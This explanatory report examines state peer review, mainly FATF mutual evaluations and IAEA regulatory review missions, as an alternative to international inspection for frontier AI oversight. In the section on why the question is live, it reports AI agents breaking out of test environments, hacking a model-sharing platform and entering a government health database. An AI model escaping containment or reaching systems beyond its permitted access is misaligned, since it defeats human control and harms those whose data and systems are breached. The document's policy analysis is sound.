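# Peer review between states as an alternative to international AI inspection

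## What peer review between states is, and why it is proposed for AI

In a peer review between states, officials from other states examine one state's laws and regulators and issue findings that the reviewed state has no legal duty to follow. Governments have used the method for decades in fields where they want to know whether other countries' rules work but would not accept a foreign body enforcing them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews each member in turn through what it calls mutual evaluations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to examine a country's nuclear and radiation safety regulator through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly reviews its members' economic policies in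 Article IV consultations, named after the treaty article that requires them. These consultations fit the definition only loosely, because IMF staff do the examining and other governments take part only when the IMF's Executive Board discusses the staff's report, but the member government is still free to ignore the advice.

The usual alternative to peer review is international inspection, in which an international body checks sites, materials or firms inside a state under rights the state has granted by treaty. The IAEA does both in the nuclear field. Its safeguards inspectors visit reactors, enrichment plants and fuel stores, count and weigh the nuclear material there, and compare the result with the government's declarations to detect diversion to weapons. Its peer review teams, from the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), assess whether the national regulator has enough competent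 staff, can order a plant to shut, and is independent of the ministries and companies with an interest in keeping the plant running. By analogy, an AI inspector might look for problems by testing a developer's unreleased model or auditing a data centre, while peer reviewers would assess whether the national authority responsible for that developer could have found the same problems itself.

### The parts of a review

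*Peer Review*, a 2002 study by Pagani for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the practice as a "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a State by other States". Its stated purpose is to help the reviewed government make better policy, adopt good practice and meet the standards that apply to it, which distinguishes it from a trial or an audit. The OECD is a body of mostly wealthy states, and its committees carry out dozens of these reviews a year. In practice a review has five parts: a standard, reviewers, a visit, a report and some follow-up.

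The reference standard is the agreed text against which reviewers judge a national regime, meaning a state's laws, regulators, powers and practice in one field. OECD's *Coopération pour le développement* (2003), which draws on Pagani, explains that some reviews look at whether a state respects policies that governments have agreed internationally, while others look at whether it applies legally binding principles. So a state may be legally bound by the standard without having a legal duty to the reviewers. Reviewers can assess the same regime for technical compliance, which is whether the required laws and institutions exist and are in force, and for effectiveness, which is whether they achieve the intended results in practice. A country could score well on technical compliance by passing a law that obliges AI developers to test models before release and setting up an office to receive the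 results, even if nobody in the office had the skill to understand them.

The reviewers are usually working officials from other member states, supported by the organisation's secretariat. They know the job, so they know where a regulator is likely to be cutting corners. They also know that their own country will be reviewed in turn, which may make them fair or lenient. Before the visit, the reviewed state normally answers a questionnaire or assesses itself. During the visit, the team interviews ministries and regulators, and often companies and outside critics. The team then drafts a report, the state comments on the draft, and in most systems a committee of member states discusses the text. The state later submits a progress report or receives a second visit. No court enforces the recommendations. If anything moves a government to act on them, it is the discomfort of explaining to its peers,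 and sometimes to the public, why it hasn't yet done so.

In a speech that the Australian Treasury published as *Peer review in the context of regional* (2019), a former vice-chair of the OECD's Economic and Development Review Committee said that this mechanism needs a high degree of trust and respect, shared information, analytical and administrative capacity, and legitimacy. The speaker added that neighbours may trust each other more but may also carry old grievances. Capacity and trust are both difficult for AI, because few governments employ people who can judge how well another government tests advanced models, and the two leading AI powers are rivals.

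### What a state gives up

Advocates often describe peer review as "sovereignty-preserving", but the term is too broad to be useful unless one specifies which of four kinds of control a state keeps. A state may control whether and when it is reviewed; which documents, people and places the reviewers see; whether the report is published; and whether it acts on the findings. It can give up any one of these and keep the rest.

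| | Decision to be reviewed | Access to information | Control over publication | Duty to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection (nuclear safeguards) | Gives up: the treaty obliges the state to accept inspectors | Gives up, within agreed limits: inspectors enter sites and check records | Gives up: the IAEA decides what it reports, though it keeps site details confidential | Gives up: the IAEA's board can demand a remedy and report a breach to the UN Security Council |
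| FATF mutual evaluation | Gives up on joining: every member has its turn | Shares: the state must produce evidence, but reviewers have no power to search | Gives up: FATF publishes the report | Keeps in law, under pressure from public listing |
| IRRS | Keeps: the team comes by invitation | Keeps: the state agrees the scope and supplies the documents | Keeps: the state can ask the IAEA to withhold the report | Keeps |
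| Article IV consultation | Gives up: membership obliges the state to consult | Shares: the state must supply the data the IMF needs | Keeps: the IMF needs the state's consent to publish | Keeps |

The inspection row describes a state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next three sections explain the basis for the other rows.

Only the IRRS preserves sovereignty on all four counts. A FATF member has given up the first and third entirely and much of the second, but it still decides what to do next. All three forms of review leave that decision to the state, and they all preserve sovereignty only in this narrow sense. Even for that decision, the table shows what the law allows and omits the consequences. FATF keeps a public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring because of serious deficiencies, and a government on it may legally do nothing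 while foreign banks grow wary of its customers.

### Why the question is live

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. OpenAI is an American company, and Australia had no regulator of its own with authority over it.

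On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. On inspection, they ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

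Some press accounts made that wording stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, described a body that would "verify compliance". The call itself is vaguer, perhaps on purpose. An institution could enable verification by sending inspectors into data centres, giving national testers a shared method, or organising reviews of each country's regulator, and a government could sign the call with any of these in mind.

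Several of the states that matter most had not signed the call at its launch. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed by 22 September. A day later, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* added South Korea, sensibly warning that not signing is different from opposing the call. The call stayed open for endorsement, and *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries had joined by mid-October.

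The absent states took different positions. France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI, and its foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards. China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Russia's stated position leaves some room for peer review but almost none for inspectors.

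The American refusal was different. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the US mission's record, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

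These speeches object both to slowing AI down and to any international authority over it. Peer review partly answers the objection to authority, because Washington would keep the power to decide, and the United States already undergoes FATF evaluations and Article IV consultations. It does less to answer the objection to slowing down, since reviewers would compare American rules with a standard that might well be stricter than the administration wants. The refusal is not total, since the United States and China reached what the Center calls a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week.

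By November, France, Japan, the UK and six other states had signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the US government did not. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They left oversight with "competent national authorities" rather than creating an inspectorate. They also recognised a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links national AI safety institutes. These are government bodies, under various official names, that test advanced models and study their risks.

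National oversight depends heavily on how competent each national authority is, but the Paris signatories did not agree to let anyone check this. They promised to compare results about models, and peer review would have them compare the authorities too.

### Inspection or review

One argument for inspection is that an AI system that escapes its developer's control can do damage in any country with an internet connection, and the people it hurts have no say over the regulator meant to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A handful of companies hold the facts that would reveal a danger early: what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved under test,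 and how far the company relies on internal deployment, meaning use of its own models inside the company before or without public release. The national regulator may never have collected those facts, and reviewers who examine only the regulator would miss whatever it had missed. Even Komaitis, who argues against a global overseer, grants that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence needed to regulate them. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that restrains its own developers wants to know that its competitor is doing the same, and a polite report every few years, built on documents the competitor chose, gives it little assurance. Nuclear safeguards inspectors can give better assurance because they measure the material themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the Council for a version of this, with evaluation and verification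 systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do.

Someone who prefers review can accept nearly all of that and answer that no state is about to let inspectors in. An inspectorate needs a treaty, and the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has rejected the idea at the UN General Assembly. A review needs a willing state, a team and a text to judge against, so a few governments could begin and others could join once they had seen what it involved. Inspectors also need something to measure. Plutonium can be weighed, but governments have yet to deliver the common methods they have promised each other for measuring dangerous AI capabilities. An inspectorate founded before those methods exist would have rights of entry but little to measure. National authorities would also do most of the work under any treaty, because they can fine a company or order it to stop. Even IAEA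 safeguards depend on each state's own system of accounting for nuclear material. Komaitis finds a precedent in internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, countries and sectors built their own incident-response teams and in 1990 linked them through a forum, without creating a world authority. Komaitis wants AI institutes to grow in the same way, until an evaluation done in London is comparable with one done in Nairobi. The proposal does not include peer review, but for evaluations to be comparable, someone would have to examine how both places do the work. The argument for review is weakest for a state that has no authority with real powers over its AI developers. Reviewers could report the absence, but the government would be free to leave things as they were.

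## How FATF mutual evaluations work

FATF runs the strictest of the three reviews, since members cannot opt out and a bad enough result can put a country on the grey list. The reviews assess countries against FATF's 40 Recommendations, which list the laws, powers and institutions governments need, such as a criminal offence of money laundering and a duty on banks to check who their customers are. FATF evaluates its own members. Regional bodies modelled on it evaluate most of the other jurisdictions that have adopted the Recommendations, under the common rules in FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023). The network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

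FATF's fifth and current round of mutual evaluations began in 2024. It follows procedures that the members adopted in March 2022 and last amended in June 2026. The October 2024 version (FATF, 2024) details the timetable and thresholds. FATF's page for the June 2026 version (FATF, 2022) lists the same factors for deciding who is evaluated first, six-year cycle and three-year period for governments to act on the findings.

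### Choosing the country and the team

The plenary, a meeting of all members held three times a year, decides the order in which countries are evaluated. The main factor is the age of a country's last report, which should ideally be between 5 and 11 years old by the time of the next one. The plenary also considers the country's risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, the size of its economy and the weight of the financial sector within it. A government may volunteer for an earlier slot. The plenary's time limits the number of evaluations. Each meeting normally discusses two or three reports, so a six-year round has room for 36 to 54. Large members are scheduled in the same way, and a team visited the United States in March 2026, according to FATF (2026).

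An evaluation team usually has five or six assessors, drawn mainly from other members, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Selection takes account of candidates' experience, impartiality and ability to communicate with "diplomatic sensitivity", as well as regional balance and the evaluated country's type of legal system. All assessors must complete a training course before taking part. FATF's secretariat drafts the legal analysis based on their conclusions.

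Some evaluations are less of a peer review because the IMF or the World Bank leads them. This may happen for five or six evaluations in a round if the country being evaluated agrees, and the plenary must approve the result before it counts. Austria's 2026 evaluation looks like one of these, because the IMF's *Austria* (2026) is a "Detailed Assessment Report", the name for a report led by IMF or World Bank staff.

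### Before the visit

An evaluation takes about a year and a half, and the visit is a small part of it.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 18 months before the plenary | The country and the secretariat agree a broad timetable |
| 7 months before the visit | The country sends an account of its risks and of changes to its laws |
| 6 months before | The team circulates a draft scoping note |
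| 5 months before | The country receives a first draft of the legal analysis |
| 4 months before | The country sends its evidence of effectiveness |
| 3 months before | The country and the outside reviewers receive a second legal draft, with provisional ratings |
| 2 months before | The team sends its initial findings on effectiveness and asks for what is missing |
| The visit | 13 to 16 working days |
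| About 5 weeks after | The country receives a first draft of the whole report |
| About 13 weeks after | The country and the outside reviewers receive a second draft |
| At least 9 weeks before the plenary | The team and the country meet face to face |
| 6 weeks before the plenary | All members receive the draft |
| At least 29 weeks after the visit | The plenary discusses and adopts the report |

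The scoping exercise determines where the team will spend its time. The country explains its own risks, in writing and in an oral presentation, and the team compares this with outside sources. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks other members and the regional bodies about their experience of working with the country. A government that has waited two years for bank records from the country can report this, although the country will see the comment and can reply. The team then writes a short note listing the areas that deserve more attention and those that deserve less. It should try to agree the note with the country, but the team makes the final decision. It can't leave a low-risk sector out of the visit.

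The desk review covers the laws. In this round the team re-examines only those of the 40 Recommendations where the country has changed its rules or FATF has changed the standard since the last assessment. The secretariat copies the other ratings across. This saves a lot of work, but an over-generous rating from ten years ago could pass into a new report. Under the procedures, assessors should therefore look for significant errors in the old report and correct them "to protect the FATF brand". For each Recommendation under review, the team marks whether the country has met, mostly met, partly met or not met each requirement. Assessors give credit for a law only if it is in force by the end of the visit, though they may mention a bill that is still before parliament.

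### The visit and the burden of proof

Assessors use the visit mainly to find out whether the laws work. They spend nine or ten days meeting ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors and private firms, and can ask to see the firms without an official present if they think that would make people more frank. They then take two or three days to agree on provisional ratings, and give the government a written summary of their main findings before they leave. The visit to Austria ran from 16 June to 2 July 2025, or 13 working days.

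Under the procedures, the government under review must demonstrate that it complies with the standard and that its system is effective. This burden seems necessary because the assessors cannot search a ministry or compel a bank to open its books, and they are in the country for only about a fortnight. The government holds the evidence they need, such as prosecution records and confiscation figures. If gaps in the evidence counted in the country's favour, governments would have an incentive to keep no statistics. If a government misses its deadlines, the team may finish the report with whatever information it has. A member of the European Union must also document the EU rules that form part of its system and help the team to meet the EU bodies that apply them.

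Under this rule, a country that does good work but records it badly will probably score below one that does the same work and has staff to write it up. Still, the rule is one of the easier parts of the FATF system to imagine in AI oversight, where reviewers would also have no power to enter premises. A government that said its institute could test frontier models would have to show reviewers the tests.

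### Two scores

Each report contains separate ratings for technical compliance with the 40 Recommendations and for effectiveness on 11 "Immediate Outcomes", which are results that a working system should produce, such as the prosecution of money launderers or the confiscation of criminal property. The scales below follow the definitions in the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for banks and other firms.

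| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the rules | Effectiveness | Is the outcome achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent; major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all, or negligibly; fundamental improvements needed |

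The word "moderate" is kinder than its definition, since a country with that rating needs major improvements.

The two scores can be far apart, as they are for Austria. On technical compliance, KnowYourCountry, a site that compiles country ratings, lists Austria as compliant with 14 Recommendations and largely compliant with 25. On effectiveness, FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) gives it one high rating, two substantial and eight moderate. Austria is therefore in the top two grades for 39 of the 40 Recommendations but only 3 of the 11 outcomes.

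*Austria falling short in fight against money laundering, says global watchdog* (Reuters, 2026) focused on one of the eight moderate ratings, the one for investigating and prosecuting money laundering. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, published its own account under a headline saying that the report "endorses" its success, because supervision of the financial sector was rated "substantial". Both accounts are fair. A mutual evaluation has no overall grade, so each agency can pick the rating that suits it.

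According to FATF (2025), the plenary adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, and the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026. The table gives the five countries' ratings on the first six outcomes, taken from FATF's consolidated list.

| Outcome | Austria | Italy | Singapore | Belgium | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding risk and coordinating policy | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |
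| 2. International cooperation | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Financial sector supervision and prevention | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |
| 4. The same for other businesses, such as casinos and estate agents | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5. Preventing misuse of companies and trusts | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
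| 6. Use of financial intelligence | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |

Half of these 30 ratings are moderate and only one is high. Assessors and fellow members are evidently willing to tell rich countries with established regulators that they need major improvements, as they told Belgium in five of its six ratings.

### From draft to plenary

The first full draft, with provisional ratings, goes to the country alone, and the government has four weeks to comment. The second draft also goes to outside reviewers, generally two from FATF's membership and one from another body that carries out assessments. The reviewers must come from countries other than the assessors'. They check that the description supports the ratings and that the team has applied the standard as other teams have. They cannot change the report. The team decides what to do with their comments,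 but it must respond to the substantive ones and tell the members about any major changes it made as a result.

At the face-to-face meeting, the team and the government try to settle their remaining disagreements. One or both co-chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group, the committee that prepares these discussions for the plenary, normally attend. All members then receive the draft and have two weeks to raise points. The co-chairs choose about five issues, and never more than seven, taking into account what the country and the other delegations most want to discuss. The committee discusses these issues first, and the plenary then discusses those that remain.

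In the plenary, the assessors present their findings, the country makes a short statement and the members debate for three or four hours. The members can change the text or a rating only by consensus. The plenary has the final say on the wording, and once adopted, the report belongs to FATF rather than the assessors. Austria's report reached the plenary 32 weeks after the visit ended. FATF published it on 30 April 2026, after one more check for quality and consistency across the network.

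### Three years to act

After the plenary, a government receives a roadmap of the most important reforms, called key recommended actions. These deal mainly with outcomes rated moderate or low, normally with no more than two or three actions for each. Austria, with eight moderate ratings, could therefore expect up to about 24 actions. FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister, and the secretariat sends the head of the country's delegation a yearly reminder.

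The country then has three years to address all of its actions "fully or largely". The level of scrutiny depends on its ratings. Most countries with good results go into regular follow-up and grade their own progress on effectiveness. Those with weaker results go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other members analyse their progress. Austria went into enhanced follow-up because it had eight moderate ratings, and six are enough. If a country has not done enough after three years, further measures follow automatically and can include a public statement of FATF's concerns.

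The worst performers go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), a committee that monitors countries with serious deficiencies. Under the October 2024 procedures, the plenary refers a country if it has any of these results:

- 15 or more Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant (the Institute for Financial Integrity's guide gives the figure as 20);
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which include the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, customer checks and the reporting of suspicious transactions;
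- nine or more outcomes rated low or moderate, at least two of them low;
- six or more outcomes rated low.

The third test is more lenient than it looks. A country rated moderate on all 11 outcomes, meaning that each needs major improvements, would not be referred to the ICRG for its effectiveness ratings.

### The grey list and the black list

After referral, a country has an observation period, usually of one year, to work through its roadmap before it can be listed. One of the ICRG's regional sub-groups then examines the results. If it does not agree that the country has fully or largely finished, it draws up a revised roadmap with deadlines, and FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the government commits and the plenary adopts the roadmap, FATF puts the country on the grey list. A grey-listed country has therefore promised to fix its problems and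 is working with FATF to do so.

FATF concentrates on countries whose failings could affect the international financial system. It gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and places with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The poorest countries normally get two years of observation instead of one. Any delegation can also nominate a country for ICRG review on the basis of direct and specific knowledge. Refusing to take part in the system, or to let its report be published in good time, is also enough to bring a state under review.

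To get off the grey list, a country must complete its roadmap and then host a visit, normally lasting two days, by at least five people who check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. Monaco was added to the list in June 2024 and had substantially completed its plan by mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF had put it on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

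A country that refuses to commit, or falls too far behind, moves towards the black list. FATF first asks its members to have their banks make extra checks on business with the country. If nothing changes, it can call for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings. Myanmar is at the first stage, and Iran and North Korea are at the second, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The notice tells American banks to take FATF's position into account in their policies. FATF's lists reach banks through national instructions like this one.

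### Members as reviewers

The evaluations are mutual because every member must supply assessors, outside reviewers and experts for follow-up. The plenary sets the minimum contribution by formula, and the secretariat tracks what members provide. A member that has not met its minimum by the end of the round, in June 2031, must pay a charge equal to the value of the contributions it failed to make. The plenary can also suspend a member for a serious or continuous failure to meet its basic commitments.

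The obligation to supply assessors keeps FATF's costs down and gives members a stake in the result. Officials who spend more than a year examining another country's system also learn what assessors will look for in their own and how another government deals with the same problems.

### Where the process can break

The Institute for Financial Integrity's guide describes the process as "designed to be rigorous, technical, and apolitical". Much of the design serves those aims, but governments make the final decision, and the plenary is the most obvious place for politics to enter.

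Because the referral thresholds are fixed numbers, a single rating can decide whether a country is referred to the ICRG. A country with two poor ratings on the core Recommendations can avoid referral, but a third triggers it. An argument about whether a gap in a law is "minor" or "moderate" may therefore be about the grey list, and the delegations hearing it have their own reports to worry about. The consensus rule gives assessors some protection, since a friendly government can't lower the standard for an ally if others object. Leaving the ICRG process also requires consensus, so a country's friends can't simply vote it out. But each public statement needs consensus too, so a few determined members could hold up a harsher one.

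How often any of this happens is hard to establish, because drafts, comments and discussions are confidential and outsiders cannot compare the ratings that assessors proposed with those the plenary adopted. The list is ambiguous evidence. None of the 22 jurisdictions that the Institute for Financial Integrity's guide named in April 2026 was a FATF member in its own right, which may be because members treat one another leniently or because a country has to pass an evaluation to join. Membership does not rule out listing, since South Africa, a member, was on the list until October 2025.

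Governments can also time their reforms. They know the dates of the visit at least seven months ahead, and a law that comes into force on its last day counts in full. This is partly a benefit of the review, since a deadline gets bills through parliament that might otherwise have been delayed for years. But a law passed for the assessors may have no budget or staff behind it. The effectiveness score is the main defence against this, because it counts only results from before the end of the visit, and a week-old law has produced no prosecutions. If a government later weakens its law, the plenary can order a new rating, but only once someone has noticed the change.

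Evaluations are a particular burden for small states. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures* describes an evaluation as "complex and time-consuming", and a country with a handful of specialists has to answer the same questions on 11 outcomes as one with hundreds. The specialists who write the answers are often needed to supervise banks. A small member must also send some of them to help evaluate other countries. In an early draft of the current procedures, FATF (2022) expected the largest members to supply assessors at least nine times in a round, and admitted that even a minimum of five was "a huge effort for smaller countries". The draft offered smaller countries first choice of assignments. The members later adopted the formula instead, with the charge for those who fall short, so a small state that cannot spare its experts can pay.

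## How the IAEA reviews nuclear regulators

The IAEA sends an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission only if a government asks for one, whereas FATF members are evaluated on a timetable set by the plenary. Governments usually make a formal request two or three years ahead. The agency can recommend a mission to a state that it thinks would benefit, and can enclose a draft proposal, but the state can decline. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) contain the current rules, which the agency summarises on its *IRRS home* page. The IAEA created the service in 2006 to replace several overlapping reviews, and its teams had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024.

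### Before the team arrives

A mission can have up to 12 modules. Modules 1 to 4 cover what every country needs, however small its nuclear sector, such as a safety law and a properly managed regulator. Modules 5 to 9 each cover one of the regulator's main jobs: licensing, assessing safety, inspecting, enforcing and writing regulations. Module 10 covers emergencies. The last two modules are optional. Module 11 covers the overlap with nuclear security, and Module 12 covers countries starting a nuclear power programme. A full-scope mission applies the first ten modules to everything the state regulates, from power reactors to radiation sources in hospitals. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility should give a reason, and the mission is then called "limited-scope".

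The host then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Its officials answer a set of questions for each module, attach documents as evidence, compare their answers with the IAEA's requirements and write an action plan for the gaps they find. Six to nine months before the visit, the host and the IAEA agree on the terms of reference. The reviewers receive the self-assessment, in English, two months before they travel.

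### The reference standard

Reviewers judge the host country mainly against the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), a 42-page document known as GSR Part 1. It belongs to the middle tier of the agency's safety standards, below a short statement of fundamental principles and above guides on how to comply.

Under GSR Part 1, a government must adopt a national safety policy, pass the necessary laws, and set up a regulator with enough legal power, money and competent staff. The law must place the main responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility. The regulator must license facilities, assess their safety, write regulations and keep the public informed. According to the requirements quoted in the IAEA's *Regulatory framework*, it must also have an enforcement policy and carry out inspections, some unannounced, putting more effort into them where the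 radiation risk is greater.

The most important requirement is independence. The government must protect the regulator's safety decisions from undue influence and separate the regulator from bodies whose interests could sway it. A ministry that promotes nuclear power should not also decide whether reactors are safe to run, as happened in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Formal separation is easy to show on an organisation chart but may mean little if the regulator depends on the same ministry for its budget. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) sets more specific requirements. A nuclear regulator may not seek or take instructions from any body that promotes nuclear energy. It must have its own budget, enough qualified staff and procedures for conflicts of interest, and be able to release safety information without another body's clearance,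 unless there is an overriding reason such as security.

### The visit

A team normally has 12 to 21 members, mostly senior regulators from other countries, who work alongside IAEA staff. An experienced regulator leads the team, and at least half of the reviewers should have taken part in a mission before, as reviewers or as hosts. The IAEA chooses the reviewers in consultation with the host to avoid conflicts of interest.

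The visit lasts between 9 and 15 days. Reviewers read documents, interview officials, and watch the regulator's staff at work in the office and on visits to the facilities they regulate. At a power station, the reviewers mainly watch what the national inspectors look at, what they miss, and what they do when an operator gives a poor answer. The team that visited the United States in 2010 spent most of its time at the regulator's headquarters, but also went to a regional office and two power stations.

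Before leaving, the team gives the host a draft report, which the host has already checked for factual errors. The final version should follow within two months of the host's written comments, and the findings usually stay the same. Unlike FATF's reports, which go to its plenary for debate, the text is not debated by a committee of governments. This gives governments one less opportunity to bring politics into the review, but other states have no formal chance to question a lenient report. The host decides whether to publish the report.

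### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The team's conclusions take three forms, which the agency defines in the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Finding | When reviewers make it | What it must rest on | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Something important in the requirements is missing, incomplete or badly implemented | IAEA Safety Requirements, such as GSR Part 1 | "The regulatory body should..." |
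| Suggestion | The regulator could work better, even if it already meets the requirements | Requirements, guides, or commitments such as codes of conduct | "The regulatory body should consider..." |
| Good practice | The host does something outstanding that other countries could copy | The same range of texts as a suggestion | Praise |

The IAEA's Safety Requirements use the word "shall". A recommendation must identify a "shall" statement that the host country has not met, so reviewers cannot make one just because their own countries do things differently. But the recommendation itself uses only "should", because the IAEA has no power to enforce it.

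An IRRS team reviews both a country's rules and how well they work in practice, but it scores neither. The IAEA therefore cannot rank countries or set a threshold at which a poor result has consequences, as FATF does for its grey list. The lack of scores probably makes governments more willing to invite a team, but it also makes the results easy to summarise favourably. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 17 senior experts finished a 12-day mission to South Korea in November 2024 and recommended that the law state the responsibility for safety explicitly and that the country bring together its scattered safety standards. Asia Business Daily's headline was *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"*.

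### The return visit

The IAEA suggests that the host invite a smaller team back after two to four years to see what has changed. The returning reviewers "close" each finding that the host has dealt with. In the follow-up missions of 2018 to 2022, they considered 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them. The share closed in individual countries ranged from 50% to 98%.

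That is a high rate, but it comes from a favorable sample, which includes only governments that asked for a second visit. Many of the findings still open concerned passing nuclear laws or giving the regulator enough money and staff. A regulator can rewrite its inspection manual by itself, but it needs parliament to pass a new law and the finance ministry to increase its budget.

### Plant reviews and safeguards

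The IAEA reviews individual power stations separately, through its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), which the agency's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* lists beside IRRS. An OSART mission examines how the operator runs one plant, including its training, maintenance and operating procedures. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* for May and June 2023 lists OSART follow-up visits to the Kalinin plant in Russia and the Belleville plant in France, and an IRRS mission to the Netherlands to review its regulation of the whole field. OSART teams also come by invitation, and their advice is not binding.

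Safeguards inspectors would not normally notice a badly trained control room crew, and a reactor can be dangerous to run even if they can account for all its fuel.

The AI equivalent of an OSART mission would be a visit by foreign experts to one developer. It would reveal more about that company than an IRRS-style mission could, but much less about whether the government would catch problems at other developers.

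### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States can also make peer review a treaty duty. Countries that have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, must report every three years on their own compliance, and the other parties review the reports without sending anyone to check them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), explains that the convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants.

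The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their latest review meeting in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. By then they had sent one another 5,481 written questions about their reports and answered all but 79, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). In the first week they split into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each country presented its report, took more questions, and agreed the conclusions with its group by consensus. The groups recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 229 items of praise.

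Parties that fail to report face no penalty. Of the 98 parties, 13 sent no report, 11 sent theirs late (including China) and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, which makes their missing reports less important for safety. But the parties concluded that poor participation limits the review, and could only "highly" encourage one another to do better.

Peer review depends on everyone agreeing whose regime is under review. At the meeting, Russia, which has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022, tried to report on the plant as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said that only Ukraine was entitled to do so, and that reports from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant risk undermining the whole process.

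New technology raises a similar problem of definition. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the French regulator ASNR, reports that France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which types of reactor count as a "nuclear installation" under the Convention. The parties will consider how to take this up before their next review meeting, in April 2029. An AI agreement designed for today's models would need such a discussion much sooner.

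### The amendment that failed

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to add a stricter safety standard to the Convention. Its December 2013 proposal would have required parties to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases of radioactive material that cause long-term contamination off the site. Under the proposal, these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out safety improvements, which would have been expensive for any country with many old reactors.

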